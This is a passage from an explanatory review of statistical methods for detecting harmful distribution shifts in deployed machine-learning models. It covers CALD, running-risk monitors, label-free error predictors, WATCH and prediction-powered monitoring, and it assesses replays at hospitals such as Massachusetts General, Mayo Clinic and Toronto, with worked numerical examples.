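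The better CALD variant for each dataset flagged at least 99% of batches in six of the seven harmful shifts. It also flagged nearly all batches in two benign shifts, the diabetes patients and the bank customers. However, a hospital must choose a variant before it can see which one does better. Averaged over the datasets, CALD with TabICL flagged 95% of harmful batches and 43% of benign ones, while CALD with TabPFN flagged 77% of harmful batches and 53% of benign ones.

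Nguyen and colleagues write that no baseline matches CALD's trade-off between the two kinds of shift, but the results for one baseline, GradOrth, give some reason to doubt this. GradOrth, which measures how strongly each case's embedding follows the main directions of the reference embeddings, alarmed on 76% of harmful batches and only 36% of benign ones. CALD on TabPFN was about as sensitive to harmful shifts but alarmed far more often on benign ones.

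On the census data, CALD's anchor loss separated men from women perfectly (AUROC 1.00), but the loss was higher on the shifted batches. The detector reacts only to low values, so it raised no alarm. In four of the benign shifts, the better variant raised no alarm at least 92% of the time. In three of these (census, states and faces), the loss rose in most runs. The Amazon reviews were the only one of the four where the lack of alarms meant that the batches were hard to tell apart.

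This reversal might be useful if it happens because the new cases are easier. The model would be more confident about easier cases, and unlearning its predictions on them could interfere more with the anchor set. But TabPFN's accuracy also rose on the diabetes patients, where the loss fell and CALD raised an alarm.

The boundary between benign and harmful is also debatable. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on chance variation:

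smallest harmful drop = √(ln 20 / 1,280) = 4.8 percentage points

where 1,280 is the number of test cases used to measure accuracy. The threshold says which drops stand out from sampling noise, not which drops a user could accept. With 5,000 test cases it would be 2.4 points, and four of the seven benign shifts would count as harmful. A bank that tolerates a loss of only four points would consider the alarms about its customers correct.

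### Why the anchor loss does not measure harm

The anchor loss depends on where all the new cases lie in the network's representation, while the error rate depends only on the cases the model gets wrong. With TabPFN, the average anchor loss fell by 0.35 on the planned diabetes admissions, where accuracy improved. At the new Camelyon17 hospital, where accuracy dropped by almost nine points, the average anchor loss fell by only 0.07.

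In a simulation with two input features, Nguyen and colleagues shifted the inputs along the boundary between the classes, which leaves accuracy unchanged. CALD detected a shift of 0.7 standard deviations little better than chance, but it flagged shifts of 2.1 and 7.1. In a test on bird images, they increased the share of birds on unusual backgrounds, and CALD's ability to detect the shift grew with the loss of accuracy. So CALD can ignore small harmless shifts and detect a harmful one more reliably as it gets worse, but large harmless shifts still cause false alarms.

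### Tuning on known shifts

The results in the table depend on information a hospital would not have. For each dataset and model, the researchers tried three learning rates and chose the largest for which the difference between shifted and unshifted batches had settled in one direction by the last 20 steps. This rule requires examples of the shift the detector is supposed to find. It also invalidates the 7% limit on false alarms, which assumes fixed settings.

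The team therefore repeated the experiment with a learning rate of 0.001 throughout. The average AUROC stayed about the same, but individual results changed a lot. AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.769 for TabICL on CIFAR-10.1 and rose from 0.675 to 0.999 for TabPFN on Camelyon17. On unshifted batches from six datasets, the false-alarm rate averaged between 6.4% and 6.8%, depending on the test conditions, which is close to the theoretical limit.

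### Adding a confidence gate

To make CALD respond to harm, the researchers added a second condition, based on the drop in confidence:

average probability of the true outcome on reference cases − average maximum probability on the new batch

This is close to the difference of confidences (DoC). The combined detector raises an alarm only if the anchor loss is low and the drop in confidence exceeds its own threshold. Because the second condition can only cancel alarms, it cannot raise the false-alarm rate.

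The team tested the gate with TabPFN at the fixed learning rate. They used the same 14 shifts and a second version of Camelyon17 with different image embeddings, which makes eight harmful shifts. The paper gives averages for CALD alone and for the combination. The averages for the confidence drop alone follow from its results for each dataset:

| Alarm condition | Silent on benign shifts | Alarm on harmful shifts |
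|---|---|---|
| CALD | 50% | 80% |
| CALD and confidence drop | 83% | 77% |
| Confidence drop alone | 76% | 97% |

The gate removed every alarm about the diabetes patients and most alarms about the credit-card customers and faces. It did not help with the bank customers, because the model's confidence fell sharply even though its accuracy fell by only 4.4 points.

Most surprisingly, the confidence drop alone (last row) raised nearly as few alarms on benign shifts as the combination did, and it detected far more of the harmful ones. It raised an alarm every time on the change from photographs to art, compared with 37% for the combination, and 98% of the time on heart patients, compared with 29%. In this experiment, also requiring an alarm from CALD mostly suppressed correct alarms.

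In the main comparison, maximum probability had looked much worse on benign shifts, partly because it always raised an alarm on the census data, while the confidence drop never did. This is probably because the researchers adjusted the direction of each baseline score to separate the samples as well as possible, so a rise in confidence could trigger an alarm as well as a fall. That adjustment is reasonable for detecting any shift, but counterproductive when the goal is to detect harmful ones.

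Basing the decision on confidence is still risky. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident model could suppress true alarms, and keep the anchor loss as their main test.

### Simulated concept and label shift

The study's last experiment produced harm that no input-based detector could find. The researchers took unshifted batches from ten datasets and systematically swapped the class labels, which changed the correct answer for each case but not its inputs. TabPFN's accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points. On nine of the ten datasets, CALD's AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its value without shift. On the forest data, it rose from 0.57 to 0.79 because the sampling procedure had also slightly changed the inputs.

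They also changed the class frequencies without changing the inputs within each class. This label shift hardly affected accuracy, but CALD detected it with an AUROC of at least 0.92 on seven of the ten datasets. On the bank and diabetes data, its AUROC was barely higher than without a shift, because the classes' inputs overlap so much that a new class mix barely changes the overall input distribution.

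## Can the error rate itself be monitored with few labels or none?

A hospital that confirms even some diagnoses after deploying a model can measure the model's error rate instead of inferring harm from the inputs. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) use the measured error rate to trigger an alarm.

### Running risk with confirmed outcomes

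Their monitor follows the running risk, which is the model's expected loss averaged over all cases since deployment. If a wrong diagnosis counts as 1 and a right one as 0, this is the average error rate so far. A labelled reference sample provides an upper confidence bound U on the reference error rate. After each confirmed diagnosis, the hospital computes a lower confidence bound L_t on the running risk. It raises an alarm as soon as

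L_t > U + τ

where τ is the tolerance. The lower bounds are anytime-valid, so the hospital can check after every patient. The probability of ever raising an alarm while the running risk is within the tolerance is at most δ, a level the hospital chooses.

This guarantee covers both stable data and benign shifts, whether covariate, label, concept or any mixture, provided that the cases are independent. In one experiment, a network trained on clean handwritten digits was tested on distorted ones, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Displacing the digits was the only distortion that consistently harmed the network, although it is arguably the mildest to a human eye.

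The confidence bounds make the alarm less sensitive. In one simulation with 1,000 labelled reference cases, U was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate. If the clinic had the same margin, a reference error rate of 8% and a tolerance of five points, its alarm threshold would be 15.5%. A harmful increase to 14% would almost never trigger the alarm, however many new outcomes arrived. A larger reference sample reduces this problem.

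Averaging over the whole deployment also delays detection of late changes. If the error rate is 8% for the first 1,000 patients and then jumps to 18%, the running risk reaches 13% only after another 1,000 patients. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm when any of them does. This weakens the guarantee to an average of at least 1/δ steps between false alarms. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies another change detector to the same problem and shows that the expected delay is shorter for larger increases in risk.

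The monitor needs outcomes for a random sample of new cases, either immediately or in later batches. If only flagged patients get a biopsy, the hospital can measure the error rate among those patients but learns nothing about missed disease. The monitor also cannot raise an alarm until the outcomes arrive. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) gives the wait as 30 to 180 days for card fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer loans.

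### A second model that predicts errors

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) replace the missing outcomes with a second model that predicts the size of the first model's error from the inputs. They argue that this can be easier than predicting the outcome, because the second model only has to identify the groups on which the first makes larger errors.

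1. The analyst trains the error predictor on labelled reference data that the main model did not train on.
2. On further labelled reference data, the analyst chooses two cutoffs: one for which true errors count as high, and one for which predicted errors raise a flag. At most 20% of the flagged cases may have low true errors. Among the pairs of cutoffs that meet this condition, the analyst takes the pair that flags the largest share of high-error cases.
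3. In deployment, the monitor tracks the share of flagged cases, using an anytime-valid bound.

Amoukou and colleagues mainly tested a version in which the reference outcomes cancel out of the final comparison. The detector raises an alarm when the share of flagged cases has risen by more than the tolerance plus the margins for sampling error, so it needs outcomes only before deployment.

The method's limit on false alarms assumes that the share of patients the predictor flags despite low errors, averaged over time, does not exceed its reference value. Suppose the predictor flags 10% of reference patients, with 8% having high errors and 2% having low ones. If it later flags 16% of patients, and false flags still account for at most 2% of all patients, then at least 14% have high errors. The assumption held in about half of the shifts tested. In the other half, the share of false flags often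 exceeded its reference value by less than one percentage point.

A new scanner can make the error predictor worse in two ways. If the predictor now flags another 6% of patients whom the model diagnoses correctly, the hospital gets a false alarm that the guarantee does not cover. If the model now misdiagnoses another 6% of patients and the predictor does not flag them, the hospital gets no alarm. This does not violate the guarantee, which limits false alarms but not missed changes. The detector also cannot respond to a new diagnostic criterion, because the predicted errors stay the same.

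Amoukou and colleagues compared the detector with the same test run on true errors. On four tabular datasets, the detector found 83% of the shifts that the true-error test found, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler detector that averages the predicted errors found 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. The error predictors explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in error, so a rough ranking of cases can be enough to detect shifts.

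However, the shifts in this experiment suited the method. The team removed certain groups from the main model's training data and brought them back during deployment. The error predictor was trained on separate data that apparently still contained those groups, so it could learn that the main model performed badly on them. A hospital has no labelled examples of a patient group that has yet to arrive, so its error predictor could not learn this in the same way.

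The team trained income models on census data from one American state and applied them to other states and years. The detector found 48% of the harmful shifts, and 2% of its alarms were false. Any increase in error counted as harmful, so some of the missed shifts may have been very small.

A comparison with the Detectron is harder to interpret. On health-survey data without a shift, the Detectron raised an alarm in 66% of batches of 100 and 88% of batches of 1,000, although its calibration should keep the false-alarm rate near 5%. Its reference sample probably differed from the supposedly unshifted data.

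### Weighting old patients to resemble new ones

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) also uses true outcomes, but it tests whether the model's errors are still as expected for the current mix of patients. Each new case gets a score, such as the absolute difference between the predicted and actual values. Its conformal p-value is the share of scores, among the reference cases and the new case itself, that are at least as large, with ties broken at random. If nothing has changed, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A betting test checks whether they are, and the bettor's running wealth is called a conformal test martingale.

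In this basic form, the test does not distinguish harmful changes from benign ones. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated two slow changes in class frequencies. One hardly affected accuracy and the other clearly lowered it, but the martingales behaved much the same in both.

WATCH therefore gives each reference case a weight that reflects how much more common its inputs have become. Suppose 5% of younger reference patients and 25% of older ones had errors at least as large as a new patient's. With the clinic's original 70/30 mix, the p-value is about 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.11. After the retirement home opens, the weights match a 50/50 mix and the p-value is 0.15. Large errors are now less unusual, so they add less evidence of a change.

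A second martingale uses only the inputs and needs no outcomes. It detects when the patient mix has changed and starts the weighting. It also helps to identify the cause of an alarm, as Prinster and colleagues illustrate with a simulation in which age is the only input to a sepsis model:

- When the patients became somewhat younger, the weights absorbed the change and there was no alarm.
- When the patients became much older than any in the training data, both martingales rose. No weighting can make the reference sample resemble patients it does not contain.
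- When the risk at a given age changed, only the martingale based on outcomes rose, which indicates concept shift.

Each case that WATCH scores needs its true outcome, because the score includes it. The input martingale alone is an ordinary label-free shift detector.

The error rate can be unacceptable even when WATCH raises no alarm. The retirement home raises the clinic's error rate, but weighting explains the increase, so it should not trigger an alarm. The bettor also bets on unusually small errors, so a concept shift that makes the model more accurate can trigger an alarm. The limit on false alarms holds only if the weights are correct, and the hospital has to estimate them.

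### Correcting synthetic labels with a few real ones

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few confirmed outcomes with many unlabelled cases. An auxiliary model, which can be a larger network or the deployed model itself, assigns a synthetic label to every case. The "synthetic error" is the rate at which the deployed model contradicts these labels. The estimated error rate is

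η × (synthetic error on unlabelled cases) + (true error on labelled cases) − η × (synthetic error on labelled cases)

where η determines how much the estimate relies on synthetic labels. Suppose the synthetic error is 6% on the unlabelled cases. On the labelled cases, the true error is 11% and the synthetic error is 7%. With η = 1, the estimate is 6% + 11% − 7% = 10%. The labelled cases show that synthetic labels understate the error by four points, and the formula adds those points to the 6%.

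This estimate is correct on average, however bad the synthetic labels are, as long as the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution. If doctors mainly confirm difficult cases, the correction will be wrong. The monitor uses the estimate in the running-risk alarm and has the same kind of limit on false alarms. Unlike the error predictor's guarantee, this limit does not depend on the quality of a second model.

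The precision of the estimate depends on the quality of the synthetic labels. Suppose there are 1,500 unlabelled cases and 100 labelled ones, of which 11 are true errors and seven are marked as errors by the synthetic labels. Using only the labelled cases, the standard error is 3.1 points. If all seven are true errors, the combined estimate has a standard error of 2.1 points, which would otherwise take about 230 labels. If only one of the seven is a true error, the standard error rises to 4.0 points, worse than without synthetic labels. Zhang and colleagues therefore recompute η from recent data at every step. η would be close to 1 in the first case and close to 0 in the second.

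Synthetic labels also widen the range of possible estimates. With η = 1, a single estimate can lie anywhere between −100% and 200%, and the confidence bounds have to allow for this. The alarm comes earlier only if the gain in precision outweighs the effect of the wider range.

In the experiments, each time step supplied one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. In the first experiment, a small image classifier received increasingly noisy photographs, and a much larger network generated the synthetic labels. The running risk passed the limit at step 600. The prediction-powered monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and the monitor that used only true labels raised one at about step 800. A label-free monitor related to that of Amoukou and colleagues raised no alarm.

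In the second experiment, a language model began to receive harder questions at step 200, and its running risk passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500 with synthetic labels and step 530 without them. With an adaptive η, better auxiliary models led to earlier alarms, on average at step 450 with GPT-4.1 compared with step 509 with the smallest model.

Using unlabelled cases modestly reduces the number of labels needed. In the image experiment, 11,400 unlabelled cases replaced about 40 labelled ones. The tests that produced these delays allow a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delays.

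### Choosing which outcomes to collect

Hospitals can also save labels by choosing carefully which diagnoses to confirm. Dolin and colleagues propose a sequence of steps for digital health. The hospital first tests for a change in the data. If it finds one, it tests whether performance has fallen by more than the tolerance. If so, it identifies the affected subgroups and collects labels from them to recalibrate the model. They describe the shortage of labels as an open problem at every stage. Their possible remedies include checking outcomes as they accumulate and active labelling, where an algorithm selects the most informative cases.

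Selective labelling requires a correction. Suppose that, after the retirement home opens, the clinic confirms the diagnoses of 80 older and 20 younger patients to get a precise estimate for the older group. The error rate in this sample is 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 5% = 13%. Weighting the two groups by their actual shares of 50% each gives the true rate of 10%.

If the hospital tests the inputs first and collects outcomes only after an alarm, it will not detect the damage from a new diagnostic criterion, because the test for concept shift also needs outcomes.

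### Replaying a change on labelled data

In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) test a model without new labels by reproducing an observed change in reference cases, whose outcomes are known. Suppose a database fault deletes the potassium values of 40% of the clinic's new patients, and the software fills the gaps with the average. The clinic can delete the potassium values of 40% of the reference patients, fill the gaps in the same way, run the model and count its errors. If the age mix has also changed, the clinic weights the reference patients to match the new mix.

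The clinic must know whether the population or the data pipeline has changed, because both can produce the same inputs. Leest and colleagues show this with a model that predicts which subscribers of a music service will leave. In one scenario, customers really listened less. In another, a failed database join set the recorded activity of half of them to zero. The table gives the mean error in estimating the model's F1, on a scale from 0 to 1:

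| What changed | Weighting, which assumes a population change | Optimal transport, which assumes a pipeline change |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recorded activity | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Replaying both changes together usually gave the best estimates. Across 12 tabular datasets with simulated missing values, the mean error in estimated accuracy was 1.7 points, compared with 2.5 for ordinary weighting and 3.4 for assuming accuracy had not changed. On the subscription data, the errors were 3.0, 4.9 and 13.5 points, respectively.

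The method can also estimate how much each repair would help. In one simulated week, a failed join affected many records, but fixing it would have helped little, and a changed payment table did more damage.

In the main experiments, the researchers introduced the faults themselves and gave the method a description of them. With four simultaneous faults, the estimates got worse as the researchers described fewer of them. In a 12-week simulation of the subscription model, outcomes took 37 days to arrive. In week 8, the model's performance dropped sharply for an unknown reason, while the share of departing customers nearly doubled. The replayed changes did not reproduce the drop, so the estimate missed it.

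### What 100 confirmed diagnoses can do

The methods differ in which labels they need and when:

| Method | Labels before deployment | Labels after deployment | Can it detect concept shift with unchanged inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running-risk monitor | To measure the reference error | A random sample | Yes |
| Error predictor | To train and calibrate the predictor | None | No |
| WATCH | To score the reference cases | Every case it scores | Yes |
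| Prediction-powered monitor | To estimate the reference error | A few random cases at each step | Yes |
| Counterfactual testing | To measure errors on replayed changes | None | No |

Solozobov confirmed the limits of label-free monitoring using data on 1.37 million loans. When he changed the outcomes but not the inputs, four label-free measures stayed exactly the same.

A large shift in the inputs can sometimes be detected with fewer unlabelled samples than the labelled samples needed to detect the rise in errors. The Detectron found the Camelyon17 shift in nearly every batch, even with only 10 unlabelled images. The error rate rose from 7% to 19% under this shift. Counting errors, with a false-alarm rate below 5%, detects that rise 76% of the time with labels for 50 randomly chosen images and 98% of the time with labels for 100.

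The labels are more useful for recognising benign shifts. If the error rate has not risen, the count of errors in 100 labelled cases raises an alarm less than 5% of the time, however much the inputs have changed. In the experiments with CALD's confidence gate, the drop in confidence was the most sensitive alarm for harm, but it also went off on about a quarter of the benign batches.

Smaller increases in error take many more labels to detect. To detect the rise from 8% to 11% under the new diagnostic criterion with 80% power, the clinic needs about 560 confirmed diagnoses. For the rise to 10% after the retirement home opens, it needs about 1,200. Synthetic labels as good as those in the favourable example above would cut these numbers by more than half, but each confirmed diagnosis would still take just as long to arrive.

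## How do detectors perform outside benchmarks?

Most of what researchers know about shift detectors in working systems comes from retrospective replays, in which they run a detector over archived data in its original order and compare the alarms with outcomes that have since arrived. Few teams have published results from live use, where staff receive the alarms while the model is in service and have to decide what to do about them. The hospital replays also rely heavily on one event, the arrival of COVID-19 in early 2020, which within weeks changed who came for an X-ray and what the X-rays showed.

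### Replaying the pandemic

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of drift detection on 239,235 chest X-rays taken from 2016 to 2020 at a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. A classifier predicted the presence of 14 conditions, and a program extracted the true labels from the radiologists' reports. The detector combined autoencoder embeddings with the classifier's outputs. It used an MMD test to compare 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from an earlier 30-day period, with a 30-day gap between the two periods.

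The detector raised delayed alarms for both the start and the end of the pandemic's first wave, while the classifier's average AUROC stayed about the same. Some delay was unavoidable because a 30-day batch that spans a change mixes old and new cases. When patient numbers fell at the start of the pandemic, the team also had to extend the batch period until it contained 500 images.

These alarms correctly detected a change in the data, although performance apparently did not decline. But a stable average AUROC is weak evidence that no harm occurred, because it does not reflect changes in prevalence and can hide a decline in one of the 14 conditions. When Kore and colleagues simulated an influx of patients from one hospital site, the averages changed by less than 3%, while the F1 scores of individual conditions changed more. The program that read the reports may also have made more mistakes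 on reports describing a new disease.

The reference sample in this replay moved forward in time, staying about two months behind the batch, so the end of the wave also raised an alarm. A moving reference makes slow change hard to detect. If the clinic's share of older patients rises by one percentage point a month, two samples of 100 patients taken two months apart differ by about two points. A test at the 0.05 level then raises an alarm about 6% of the time, barely more often than on stable data, even though the share of older patients grows from 30% to 50% over 20 months.

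Kore and colleagues also simulated changes in the patient mix by replacing part of a batch with patients from one group. With 500 images per sample, the p-value never fell below 0.1, even when they replaced half of the batch with men. With 4,000 images, it fell below 0.05 once they had replaced 40%, but a small hospital may need months to collect that many X-rays. If half of the patients were men to begin with, replacing 40% of the batch with men raises their share to 70%. Counting the men in the patient records would detect such a rise almost every time with 500 patients.

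Some groups were much easier to detect than others. With 4,000 images, replacing 5% of the batch with patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but it took 30% for patients over 65. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference, but group size explains part of it. Young adults make up 6% of the patients, so replacing 5% of the batch nearly doubles their share, to 10.7%. Patients over 65 make up 62%, so the same replacement raises their share only to 63.9%. Group size does not explain why a surplus of outpatients, a small group, was harder to detect than a surplus of inpatients.

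### A fixed reference at Massachusetts General Hospital

Merkow and colleagues replayed 90,581 chest X-ray examinations from Massachusetts General Hospital, using data from October to December 2019 as a fixed reference sample. Their monitor, MMC+, measures how far the last 30 days of data lie from that sample. It combines distances for image metadata, embeddings and model outputs into one number and raises an alarm when that number is 10 or more. The team chose this threshold with a rule that required no examples of shifted data.

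MMC+ rose sharply in mid-March 2020 and stayed high until the data ended in mid-2021. If the shift began on 10 March, when Massachusetts declared a state of emergency, the monitor missed 27 of 479 shifted windows, all 27 in the first month, and raised no false alarms in 234 stable windows. These counts provide less evidence than their size suggests, because successive windows start one day apart and all the shifted windows belong to a single event. Judging by the dates, about 165 of the stable windows ended before 2020, in the months that supplied the model's training data and the reference sample. The rest cover little more than two months.

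To see whether the alarms indicated harm, Merkow and colleagues checked how often the AUROC for each finding stayed within three standard deviations of its reference average:

| Finding | No alarm | Alarm | Main change during the pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 71% | 5% | Worse |
| Lung opacity | 83% | 10% | Better |
| Pneumonia | 91% | 51% | Slightly better |
| Pleural effusion | 100% | 89% | Both directions |
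| Collapsed lung (pneumothorax) | 100% | 100% | None clear |

A high MMC+ value has been described as a "sensitive but not specific" sign of a change in performance. An alarm meant that the AUROC had become less predictable and could have risen or fallen.

The metadata show a likely reason for the worst loss. Technologists took fewer than 20% of the X-rays from front to back before the pandemic, but over 40% by mid-2020. The heart looks larger in these images, which makes it harder to judge whether it really is enlarged. A chart of X-ray direction alone would have been more informative for the hospital than the combined score.

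Once the score had risen, later problems could not trigger a separate warning. Merkow and colleagues therefore tried a new reference sample, from October to December 2020, and the score returned to its normal range. The model was still performing poorly on enlarged hearts at that time. A hospital that changed the reference sample without first checking the model would have ended the warning and made a period of poor performance its new baseline.

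### Laboratory changes in seven Toronto hospitals

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, used the records of 143,049 patients admitted to seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. Their model used laboratory results and other data to predict whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. The detector ran an MMD test on the model's outputs. The team simulated the part of the study labelled "prospective" using archived data.

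In 2015, two hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, and the detector raised no alarm. It did raise alarms when doctors at another hospital began to order fewer tests for BNP, a marker of heart failure, and, at a different time, for D-dimer, a marker of blood clots. The detector monitors the model's predicted risk of death, so it can respond to a change in testing only if the change alters those predictions. The model may have made little use of troponin. The article reports that the model performed worse after the BNP and D-dimer changes but reports no such loss for troponin, so it is unclear whether the detector should have raised an alarm for that change.

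The losses were large in some patient groups. AUROC fell by 0.12 for respiratory diseases after both changes, and by 0.26 for diseases of the nervous system after the BNP change. Some of these losses may be noise, because the team compared many diagnostic groups, some of them small. The standard deviations it reports come from retraining the model five times with different random starts, so they do not include chance variation between patients.

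Subasri and colleagues detected no shift when they compared the COVID-19 pandemic period as a whole with earlier data. They detected one only when they used a two-week window that moved forward day by day. That shift appeared in April 2020, during the first wave and lockdown. A longer batch gives a test more power to detect a lasting change but dilutes a short one.

The team also updated the model whenever the detector raised an alarm, and reported an AUROC 0.44 higher than that of a model left unchanged during the pandemic. This figure is hard to accept. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored 0.56 at best, close to guessing, yet the same study reports values of about 0.8 for most groups of patients.

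### Two commercial products in the British health service

Luis and colleagues simulated deploying two commercial X-ray products on archived images, 898 from one NHS trust and 564 from another. Some of the authors work for Newton's Tree, the company that makes the monitoring platform.

The platform flagged 78 of the 898 images from the first trust (8.7%) as unusual. That share is largely a result of the threshold, which the team set slightly above the 90th percentile of the same images' scores. A threshold set this way would flag nearly a tenth of any collection. According to the paper, 90% of the flagged images had a real quality problem, such as poor positioning. But the team had chosen the sample to include enough images with artefacts, which makes a high percentage easier to reach than in routine work. The paper gives no corresponding figure for the unflagged images.

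The CUSUM charts of the products' outputs gave four signals, including an unexpected rise in one type of lung opacity. Each chart had a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the team did not correct for the number of charts. At that rate, eighty stable charts would produce four false alarms on average. Without diagnoses, nobody can tell whether any of the four signals mattered.

The study has no such results for the second trust because the platform deletes raw monitoring data after 30 days and the team extracted it too late. Many outcomes take much longer than 30 days to arrive, so a hospital with this deletion setting could not check its old alarms once the diagnoses came in.

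Luis and colleagues also tracked how often human readers accepted the products' findings. At the second trust, acceptance rose from about 70% to 83% over ten sessions, according to their regression. The readers may have learned to use the product well, or they may have stopped checking its findings. A hospital that used acceptance in place of true outcomes would record an improvement in either case.

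### Live monitoring at Mayo Clinic

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes live monitoring of 17 radiology algorithms at Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Staff receive automated alerts every day, check dashboards every week and review each algorithm once a year. They also run Kolmogorov–Smirnov and chi-squared tests on scanner settings and patient characteristics, but these tests uncovered none of the failures described in the paper.

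Two algorithms stopped receiving images. For one, somebody had changed the description of a type of scan, so the routing software no longer recognised it. For the other, a change to the technical infrastructure had cut the connection. Staff noticed because the weekly run counts fell to zero. A two-sample test could not have caught either failure, since there was no deployment batch to test.

Each of these algorithms normally runs about 30 times a week, so a week without runs is clearly abnormal. Others run only three or four times a week. If runs are independent, an algorithm that averages three a week has no runs in about one week out of 20, so staff would have to wait longer before suspecting a fault.

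A third failure involved new CT scanners. An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck kept crashing, and specialists then needed 44 minutes per case instead of 19. They filed tickets, but each case looked like a separate problem. The cause became clear only at the annual review, when the team compared failed and successful scans. The new scanners often produced larger images with thinner slices, which the algorithm could not process. A chi-squared test confirmed the link to the scanners, so statistics helped diagnose a failure that people had already noticed.

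Another live system at Mayo Clinic comes closer to measuring the quality of its alarms. *Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach* (Seheult, Otteson and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that searches blood and bone marrow samples for leukaemia cells left after treatment. A technologist reviews every result, so the laboratory has a label for each sample.

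The detector compresses each sample's data with principal components, reconstructs them, and raises an alarm if the reconstruction error is more than three standard deviations from the reference average. In the first six months it raised an alarm on 26 of 874 samples, all of which proved unusual when the laboratory investigated them. Seventeen contained very large numbers of leukaemia cells, which were rare in the training data, and the other nine contained different cancers or cells with unusual features.

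But the network can be right about unusual samples and wrong about ordinary ones. It missed 13 positive samples that the technologists caught. It probably caught the 17 samples full of leukaemia cells. If so, at most nine of the 13 missed samples raised an alarm, and at least four did not.

The laboratory has a separate rule for detecting a shift in the whole data stream. The rule requires at least five samples on the same day to lie outside the range in the same direction. This never happened, and Seheult and colleagues conclude that the process was stable. However, the laboratory receives only about seven samples per working day. If a bad batch of reagent pushed 30% of samples over the limit, the rule would trigger on only 3% of days, or about once every seven weeks. A weekly count would reveal the same fault in the first week, with about ten alarms instead of the usual one.

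The labels also show a drop in accuracy that the detector did not flag. Over the six months, the network alone had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 59%, which implies an accuracy of about 79%, compared with 90.4% in the validation study before deployment. The two sets of samples may have differed in difficulty, and the technologists' corrections kept the errors from reaching patients. Still, a laboratory that relied on the drift rule alone would have had no reason to investigate the drop.

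### Sales forecasts, loans and online comments

Outside medicine, outcomes sometimes arrive quickly enough to check every alarm. In March 2022, Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues monitored three of IBM's deployed sales-forecasting models (*A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples*, 2022). Each model predicts a product's average daily sales over a week, so the true value is known seven days later. They compared the models' inputs and predictions with the training data every day for one to three and a half weeks.

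Every Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was highly significant, yet the models' errors remained stable. With 332,000 cases in each sample, a gap of 0.0033 between the two distribution curves is enough for significance at the 0.05 level. On one day the gap was 0.065, with a p-value far below 10⁻¹⁶, but the two curves had almost the same shape. Because no harmful change occurred in this period, the test's precision as an alarm for harm was zero and its sensitivity remains unknown.

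Engineers interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) complained that alerts based on the distance between old and live data produced too many false positives. They worried less about slow natural change than about missing or corrupted data, which had caused sharp drops in performance. One engineer admitted having no idea how well the models performed on live data, because feedback took so long to arrive.

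The credit and content moderation studies used archived data, and neither reports how many alarms were worth acting on. Solozobov replayed 11 years of loans with a fixed reference sample and artificially corrupted some of the data. In the later years, ordinary changes in lending had already pushed the combined alarm score to its maximum, so the corruption could not raise it. The PSI values behind the score still responded to corrupted inputs. The combined score ended up permanently in alarm, as did the one at Massachusetts General Hospital, which also used an old reference sample.

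*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor for a model that detects toxic comments. The monitor triggers a model update when any one of seven measures crosses its threshold. If the measures were independent and each had a 5% false-alarm rate, 30% of stable batches would trigger an update. One measure needs labels, because it tracks the share of comments that are toxic but that the model let through. The updates helped on archived comments, raising the share of toxic comments that the model caught from 84.5% to 87.8% on one collection.

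### Why benchmark rates do not carry over

Benchmarks usually switch from old data to new at a known moment, and the new data stay shifted. In Toronto and Mississauga, the shift came in waves, was mixed with normal cases, and partly reversed. Under these conditions, a detector's sensitivity depends on how long its window is relative to the event. A benchmark with an abrupt, lasting shift does not test this.

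Simulated shifts can also make the link between change and harm look closer than it is. In *CHEXSTRAY*, Soin, Merkow and colleagues (2022) tested MMC+'s predecessor by simulating drift in a stream of archived Spanish X-rays. Its drift score followed AUROC so closely that they called it "a strong proxy for ground truth performance". In the replay of the real pandemic, the MMC+ score rose while AUROC fell for some findings and improved for others. Deliberately degrading images usually harms the model, and degrading them further does more harm. The pandemic changed many things at once, and some of the changes made the model's task easier.

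The stable data in benchmarks also vary too little, since they are usually random draws from the reference sample. Real weeks differ even when nothing is wrong. Suppose holidays and weather make the clinic's true share of older patients vary from week to week around 30%, with a standard deviation of four percentage points. In batches of 100, an alarm at 39 or more older patients then goes off in about 8% of normal weeks, compared with 3.4% if the batches were random draws. Larger batches make this worse, because the test becomes precise enough to detect the ordinary variation. With 1,000 patients, a threshold that gives 5% false alarms on random draws gives about 29% in these weeks.

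This helps explain why Merkow and colleagues found p-values hard to use. When they ran two standard p-value monitors on the Massachusetts data, both regularly crossed their thresholds, even in periods without a major shift.

### How many alarms are real?

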